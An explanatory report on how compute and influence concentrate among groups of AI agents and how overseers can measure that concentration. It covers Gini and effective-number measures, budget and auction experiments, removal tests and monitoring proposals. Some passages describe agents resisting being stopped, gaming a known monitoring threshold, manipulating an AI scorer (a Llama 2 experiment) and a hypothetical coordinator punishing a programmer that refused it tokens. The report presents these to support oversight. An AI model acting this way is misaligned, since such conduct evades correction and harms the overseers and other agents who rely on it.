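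Cao and colleagues prove that, in a very large population, the distribution of wealth settles into a single stable pattern under mild conditions on how it starts. They also prove that a higher floor reduces inequality in this final pattern, or at least doesn't increase it, if there is no ceiling. Their formula for the Gini coefficient simplifies to

G = *m*(*m* + 1) / (μ(2*m* + 1)),

where μ is average wealth and *m* is the difference between average wealth and the floor. If the average is 5, the coefficient is 0.55 without a floor and 0.24 with a floor of 3. A ceiling of 10 and no floor would give 0.36.

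They conjecture that, starting from the same distribution, a higher floor or a lower ceiling does not increase inequality at any point. Their simulations support this, but they have not proved it.

The agents in this model don't choose anything, so it can't show how floors and ceilings on tokens affect power. Dependence theory suggests that the two would work differently. If an agent needs 5,000 tokens a day to keep running, a floor that guarantees that amount means nobody can threaten its survival by withholding tokens, however many they hold. It might still depend on others for larger projects. A ceiling limits how many tokens one agent can stockpile, but the agent may get around it by storing tokens with its copies. A ceiling also doesn't limit the power of an agent that allocates tokens to others but holds none itself.

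### Do models divide a budget sensibly?

Markets and delegation rely on agents knowing where extra compute would help most. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a model six problems and one budget to share among them. Each set had three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, from mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The budget was 20 or 80 percent of what the model used without a limit.

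With the larger budget and no tools, an equal split was estimated to beat the models' own division for three of six models. The researchers didn't run the models with an equal split. Instead, they used many earlier attempts at each problem on its own, and counted a problem as solved if any successful attempt had used no more than a sixth of the budget. This method favors the equal split because it gives a model several chances at each problem, while a model dividing its own budget had only a single run. For example, a model that solves a problem 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. The result suggests that these three models divided their budgets poorly, but an actual equal split might not have done better.

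With the smaller budget, the models most often missed problems they could have solved because they had spent the budget on others. With the larger one, they more often stopped after partial progress. Models with nearly equal scores on other tests differed widely in how much of their ability they lost under a shared budget, so general ability didn't explain which models did well. Simple fixed schedules helped in six of nine comparisons with a small budget and tools, but no schedule was best for every kind of problem.

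In the experiment, one model divided a budget among its own problems, not among other agents. But a coordinator that divides tokens among sub-agents faces a similar choice, and a strong model may not be good at making it.

### Language models in a double auction

Auctions also require agents to agree on a trade before time runs out. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both make offers, and a trade happens when a buyer's offer meets a seller's. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, using language models instead of people. In theory, six trades per round at $2 would produce the largest possible gain. The table shows the fifth and last round, averaged over ten runs for each model. Price spread is how far prices typically were from $2, as a percentage of $2.

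| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price spread | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| People in 1962 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |

None of the three groups fully reached the predicted price and number of trades, and only the smallest model moved steadily towards them. GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers one cent at a time until the round ended, so many profitable trades never happened. The program allowed at most 300 turns per round, and Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have led to more trades. These models are no longer current, and the experiment wasn't designed to test the effect of model size.

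If agents sold compute this way, some of it might sit idle while they haggled. Google's system avoids this because a program places the bids and calculates the price. A group of AI agents could use such a program too, but its designers would influence who gets compute.

### Shared pools and hidden budgets

Some developers let agents draw from a common pool instead of dividing the compute budget among them. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested how 41 models behave in such situations. In one game, ten players shared 100 units and could each take up to ten. What they left was tripled and divided equally. Each unit taken gave the player one unit but reduced the amount shared by three, so the group did best if nobody took anything. The models came close to this in only 0.5 percent of cases. Some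 small models took nearly the maximum, while several larger ones took about four or five units, so without quotas the least restrained agents would get the most compute.

The researchers then had four teams of two or three agents analyze data and write a scientific report, all paying for tokens from one pool of $0.50 to $10. Agents could see the whole budget, only their own team's spending, or neither. Hiding the budget had no clear effect on the accuracy, quality or completeness of the reports. The estimated effect on accuracy was −0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95 percent interval: −0.008 to 0.001).

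The lack of a clear effect from seeing the budget doesn't mean that agents ignore budgets. Budget size had no clear effect either, even though the largest budget was 20 times the smallest, so the limit may seldom have constrained the agents. The program also warned agents when 30 percent of the money was left and told them to finish when 15 percent was left, which may have made up for not seeing the balance. Kumar and colleagues measured report quality, so the results don't show whether seeing the budget changed which team used most of it.

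## What should overseers measure, and when should they worry?

Overseers can read each agent's token use off a bill. It is harder to tell whether the other agents could manage without that agent, or would give in if it made a demand. Several measures of concentration help, but each can miss a powerful agent or flag a harmless one.

### The case for monitoring

If most of a group's work passes through one agent, a fault in that agent can stop the whole group, and its mistakes can spread. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. Its accuracy on factual questions about the articles fell from about 96 percent at first to below 60 percent after the eighth rewrite. A relay that summarizes messages may lose facts in the same way, passing its errors to every agent that relies on it.

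An agent with bad aims can do more damage. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, cites research in which one persuasive adversary lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A group can also have a weak point that a map of its messages doesn't show. If all its agents run on the same model, they may all fail on the same input even though none is a hub.

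Dependence can make an agent hard to switch off. If one agent sets the schedules for a hospital's other agents, stopping it may do more immediate harm than leaving a suspected fault in place. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, add that stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the work it has already delegated, so overseers need to track that work too. They also warn that a group of agents with a great deal of power and compute could use those resources to resist being stopped. They raise this as a concern about future networks and have not observed it.

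### The case against alarm

Dividing work unevenly is often efficient. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* tested teams in which one model plans and another carries out the plan. When Claude Opus 4.6 planned and the much cheaper Qwen3.5-27B executed, the team solved 80.6 percent of a set of mathematics problems at $0.108 per problem. Opus in both roles solved 80.2 percent at $1.283 per problem. If an overseer replaced the mixed team with Opus in both roles because one agent did most of the work, the cost would rise about twelvefold and the team would not solve more problems.

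A hub can also be easier to watch than a mesh, in which every agent talks to every other. Twenty agents have 19 links if one of them is the hub, and 190 in a mesh. Tomašev and colleagues propose creating go-betweens for this purpose. For example, agents that run code would have to go through a monitored gateway to contact agents that hold data. A gateway makes oversight easier only if the overseers control it or can trust its records.

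Finally, results from small simulations may not hold in real deployments. The main test of allocation authority had only 12 worlds, and each version of the Energy Society ran five times. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents capturing shared infrastructure at scale. Larger simulations would not necessarily solve this problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that a simulation has to be realistic enough to make useful predictions but simple enough to run and analyze.

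### The effective number of agents

The simplest warning sign is one agent's large share of a resource. To summarize all the shares in one figure, overseers can calculate the effective number of agents,

N = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²),

where *s* is each agent's share. Four equal agents give 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1/0.52, or about 1.9, so the group is as concentrated as one with slightly fewer than two equal agents. Shares of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 have the same Gini coefficient, 0.45, but give an effective number of 2.4. The effective number is lower for the group with one dominant agent because squaring gives large shares more weight.

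The result depends on what counts as one agent. If the agent with 70 percent of the tokens registers as seven agents with 10 percent each, the group appears to have ten equal members. The effective number of agents rises from 1.9 to 10, although the same owner still controls 70 percent of the tokens.

### One ledger, several verdicts

This problem also arises in practice. In *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, Liu, Ji and Lin (2026) examined the public records of two digital tokens, UNI and LINK, over the same 90 days. UNI holders can vote on the rules of the Uniswap exchange, while LINK belongs to Chainlink, a service that supplies data to programs on blockchains. The researchers used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all percentage shares. Dividing 10,000 by this index gives the effective number of holders.

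| Who counts as a holder | UNI index | UNI effective holders | LINK index | LINK effective holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every address with a balance | 872 | 11 | 135 | 74 |
| Only addresses active in the 90 days | 2,336 | 4 | 135 | 74 |
| Every address except the issuer's and those of destroyed tokens | 109 | 92 | 115 | 87 |
| Every address, merging those known to share an owner | 962 | 10 | 562 | 18 |

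US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, and Liu, Ji and Lin treat values below 1,000 as unconcentrated. UNI can fall on either side depending on which addresses are counted. LINK's index quadruples when addresses with the same owner are merged, mainly because seven equal reserve wallets become one holder. The Gini coefficient stays at about 0.99 for LINK and 0.998 for UNI because each ledger has hundreds of thousands of addresses, and merging a few large ones hardly changes the distribution.

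Whom to count depends on the question. In a group of AI agents, a developer's token reserve matters more for judging who could suddenly supply more compute than for judging which agents can act today. Overseers should therefore choose whom to count before they see the result, and report how much the result changes under other reasonable choices.

The study is strong evidence that measurement choices matter. It can't show how scarcity affects AI agents, because the addresses belong to people, companies and programs, and the study didn't vary a resource cap.

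### Spending is not influence

Token shares can mislead even if overseers count the right agents. In one team from *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, MiniMax-M2.7 was the planner and GLM-5.1 was the executor, which carried out the plan. For each financial question, the planner wrote 634 tokens and the executor read 239,071, but most of what the executor read was the record of its own earlier steps, not new decisions. These figures also compare one agent's writing with another's reading, so cost is a fairer measure.

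The researchers also measured how much each role limited a team's accuracy. They replaced a small model with a larger one from the same family, first in one role and then in the other. On the financial questions, a larger executor raised accuracy from 28.7 to 60.0 percent with the small planner and from 20.0 to 57.3 percent with the larger planner. The average of these two gains, called the executor's Shapley value, was 34.3 percentage points. The table compares such gains with the usual difference in cost.

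| Task | Executor's cost relative to planner's | Gain from a stronger planner (points) | Gain from a stronger executor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 2.1 | 29.0 | 3.0 |
| Software repair | 4.3 | 20.0 | −0.5 |
| Financial documents | 6.2 | −5.7 | 34.3 |
| General tool use | 10.2 | −1.5 | 12.6 |
| Mathematics | 13.8 | −3.1 | 28.1 |

The executor cost more than the planner on every task, but the planner's quality mattered more on two of them, medical records and software repair. An overseer who watched only the more expensive role would have watched the less important one on those two tasks. Cost was still of some use as a guide, since the executor's quality mattered more on the three tasks where the cost difference was largest.

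Even these gains show only where a better model would help, not which agent has the power to steer the team towards a different goal. A planner could redirect the team with one sentence if the executor follows its instructions without checking them.

A more direct approach is to estimate how much each agent's opinion counts in the group's conclusion. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, distinguish what an agent can see from what actually influences it. Their model gives each source a score *s*, based on how much the reader sees of it and how central it is. The reader's attention to source *j* is then

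*C*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ^(1/β) / Σ *s*ₖ^(1/β),

where β is the width of attention. Suppose a reader has three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If β is 1, attention follows the scores. If β is 0.3, the top source gets 81 percent of the attention, and the effective number of sources falls from 2.6 to 1.5.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that if attention is narrow enough and everyone favors the same source, the group's conclusion is worth at most eight independent opinions, however many agents the group has. Wide attention doesn't always solve the problem. If 100 agents in a ring network keep averaging what they read, their starting opinions eventually count equally. In a star network, the hub's starting opinion can eventually count for half of the result, and the group is then worth only about four independent opinions.

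Narrower attention also made groups herd in the researchers' experiments with language models. But a program used the formula to choose which messages each agent saw, so the experiments show the effect of filtering what agents read, not how language models divide their attention when they can read everything. The researchers also propose a rule that reduces attention to a source as it becomes more popular. This improves accuracy in their model if all agents are equally reliable, but it could hurt a group whose most popular member knows more than the others.

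### Betweenness and removal tests

Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others. In a star with a hub and three outer agents, all three pairs of outer agents communicate through the hub, so its betweenness is 3. If a second hub also connects to all three, each pair has two equally short routes and each hub scores 1.5. Messages can now go through either hub, so neither is necessary, but both still have a fairly high score. Overseers can therefore use betweenness to find possible brokers, but not to establish that other agents depend on them.

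Betweenness can also fail in large, sparse networks, where calculating it exactly takes too long and analysts estimate it from a sample of routes. In one week with 550,233 active LINK addresses, Liu, Ji and Lin found that such an estimate gave 99.2 percent of addresses a score of zero. They also tested how well different measures recognize addresses that a public directory labels as core infrastructure. In a smaller LINK network, two standard centrality measures, including betweenness, ranked a labeled address above an unlabeled one 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A fuller set of simple features, including the number of trading partners, reached about 90 percent.

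Researchers used a more elaborate machine-learning model to search for hidden brokers, which are addresses with many partners, little or no balance and no public label. The model found 30 on LINK and 18 on UNI, including 12 that appeared on both. Researchers could trace 37 percent of the LINK brokers to known routing services, compared with 35 percent of other low-balance addresses with about as many partners, so counting partners worked about as well as the model. A list of token balances would have missed all of these addresses.

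The hidden brokers may not have had much power, though. Transfers on each ledger were about as concentrated as if 25 senders had equal shares, and roughly four in ten of the top 50 senders changed from week to week, so users may have had other routes. The study didn't test what would happen if a broker stopped working.

A removal test does this by comparing how much the group achieves with and without an agent. It comes closer to measuring dependence, but it has problems of its own:

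- If two agents can replace each other, removing either costs nothing, while removing both may stop the group. Overseers therefore need to test some pairs as well as single agents.
- A sudden removal may cause a large loss that disappears once the others find new partners. The deletions in the Moltbook data left no time for this.
- A useful specialist also causes a large loss. To find out whether the group depends on that particular agent, overseers can replace it with another agent and see how much of the loss remains.

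Testing this on a working system could cause the harm that overseers want to prevent, so it is safer to test it on a copy. But the copy may not include outside customers or suppliers that matter in practice.

### Who decides, and who is left out?

An agent with few tokens and few messages may still decide who gets work. Overseers should record which agent made each assignment, how often it chose itself, and how long other agents went without a task. Long exclusions can happen by chance. Suppose a program gives tasks to three of six agents, picked at random each day. Over 25 days, the chance that at least one agent goes five days in a row without a task is about 90 percent. Overseers should compare exclusions with what chance would produce, and check whether they follow a refusal or a lost vote.

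Overseers also need to know who can change the rules. In the UNI ledger, two addresses that can vote hold enough tokens to reach the 4 percent quorum for changing Uniswap's rules, although other holders could still outvote them. Fifty-two addresses could propose a change, but an overseer who looked only at transfers would miss 37 of them because they neither sent nor received any during the 90 days.

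Complaints are not a reliable substitute for such records, since people with the weaker model in Project Deal didn't seem to notice their losses. Searching messages for promises isn't a reliable substitute either, as the audit of Zhang and Shang's worlds showed.

### Who could do the watching?

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. If one organization runs all the agents, it can log their messages, change their budgets and switch them off. If several organizations share a platform under agreed rules, its operator can see who deals with whom. On the open internet, there may be no operator between the agents, so nobody may be able to detect that a few of them are gaining a large share of capability.

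Suppose 50 companies each use the same outside agent for a small part of their scheduling. Each company's records list the agent as a minor supplier, and no company can tell from its own records that all 50 would have problems if the agent failed. The companies could combine their records, but Reid and colleagues describe methods for this as early-stage. It is also often unclear who owns an agent. On Moltbook, security researchers identified only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

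A single organization can still partly protect itself by capping its own agents' spending and number of copies, limiting what they do with unknown agents, and stopping them automatically if they act too fast. But no organization has the authority to halt a failure that spreads across several platforms.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* proposes monitoring networks as a whole, including how central AI agents are, whether they form clusters, and how much they deal with each other instead of with people. Overseers could then concentrate on the most critical agents and connections. It also recommends using different models to reduce shared failures and developing ways to monitor agents without exposing their users' private information.

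Tomašev and colleagues propose markets with built-in controls. Software would track compute, dependence and concentrated power, and look for stable groups of agents that are becoming unusually capable together. If one group took too much compute, the system could slow it down, isolate it or give it a strict quota. Several independent human overseers would have the authority to investigate and intervene. Agents could learn to stay just below a known threshold, so some triggers would be secret and change over time.

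These controls could create new problems. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that whoever captures the central monitoring system could disable it or use it as a weapon. A quota on every agent could also backfire, because agents that lose their spare tokens may no longer be able to bypass a broker.

People can't read every message, so AI systems would have to do some of the monitoring, and agents may try to manipulate those monitors. In another experiment from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on documents that described such manipulation, then asked it to write film reviews that would get high scores. It tried to manipulate the scoring system in 4 percent of cases when told that another language model would do the scoring, and never when told that a person would. The model is old and learned the methods from its training documents, so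 the rate is weak evidence about current agents. But the experiment shows that a model can try to manipulate an AI overseer without being told to.

### A harmless specialist and a worrying coordinator

Imagine two teams of four agents that each complete 100 coding tasks a week. In both, a tester uses 70 percent of the tokens, while a coordinator and two programmers use 10 percent each, so the effective number of agents is 1.9. The overseers run removal tests on copies of the teams and check the records of who received work.

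| Observation | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per week without the tester | 40 | 40 |
| Tasks per week with a replacement tester | 95 | 95 |
| Tasks per week without the coordinator | 90 | 30 |
| Tasks per week with a replacement coordinator | 98 | 35 |
| Who assigns the work | A program | The coordinator |
| Longest time a programmer went without work | 2 days | 10 days, after it refused to give the coordinator tokens |

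Keeping a spare tester ready is probably enough, even though the tester looks like the main concern by token use alone. Removing this useful specialist means 60 fewer tasks get done each week, but a replacement restores nearly all of them.

The coordinator in team 2 uses few tokens but is much harder to replace, because only it has the records of unfinished work and the programmers have no tokens to spare for contacting the tester directly. The programmer's ten-day exclusion after the refusal is hard to explain by chance. If each programmer normally had a 50 percent chance of getting work on any day, the chance of getting none for ten days would be about one in 1,000. The overseers should still check for an innocent reason, such as a lack of tasks that suited that programmer.

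If overseers find none, they can let a program assign the work, store the records where every agent can read them, and give the programmers enough tokens to contact the tester. They should then repeat the removal test. If the team still completes only about 30 tasks without the coordinator, the team depends on the coordinator for something the overseers have not yet found.
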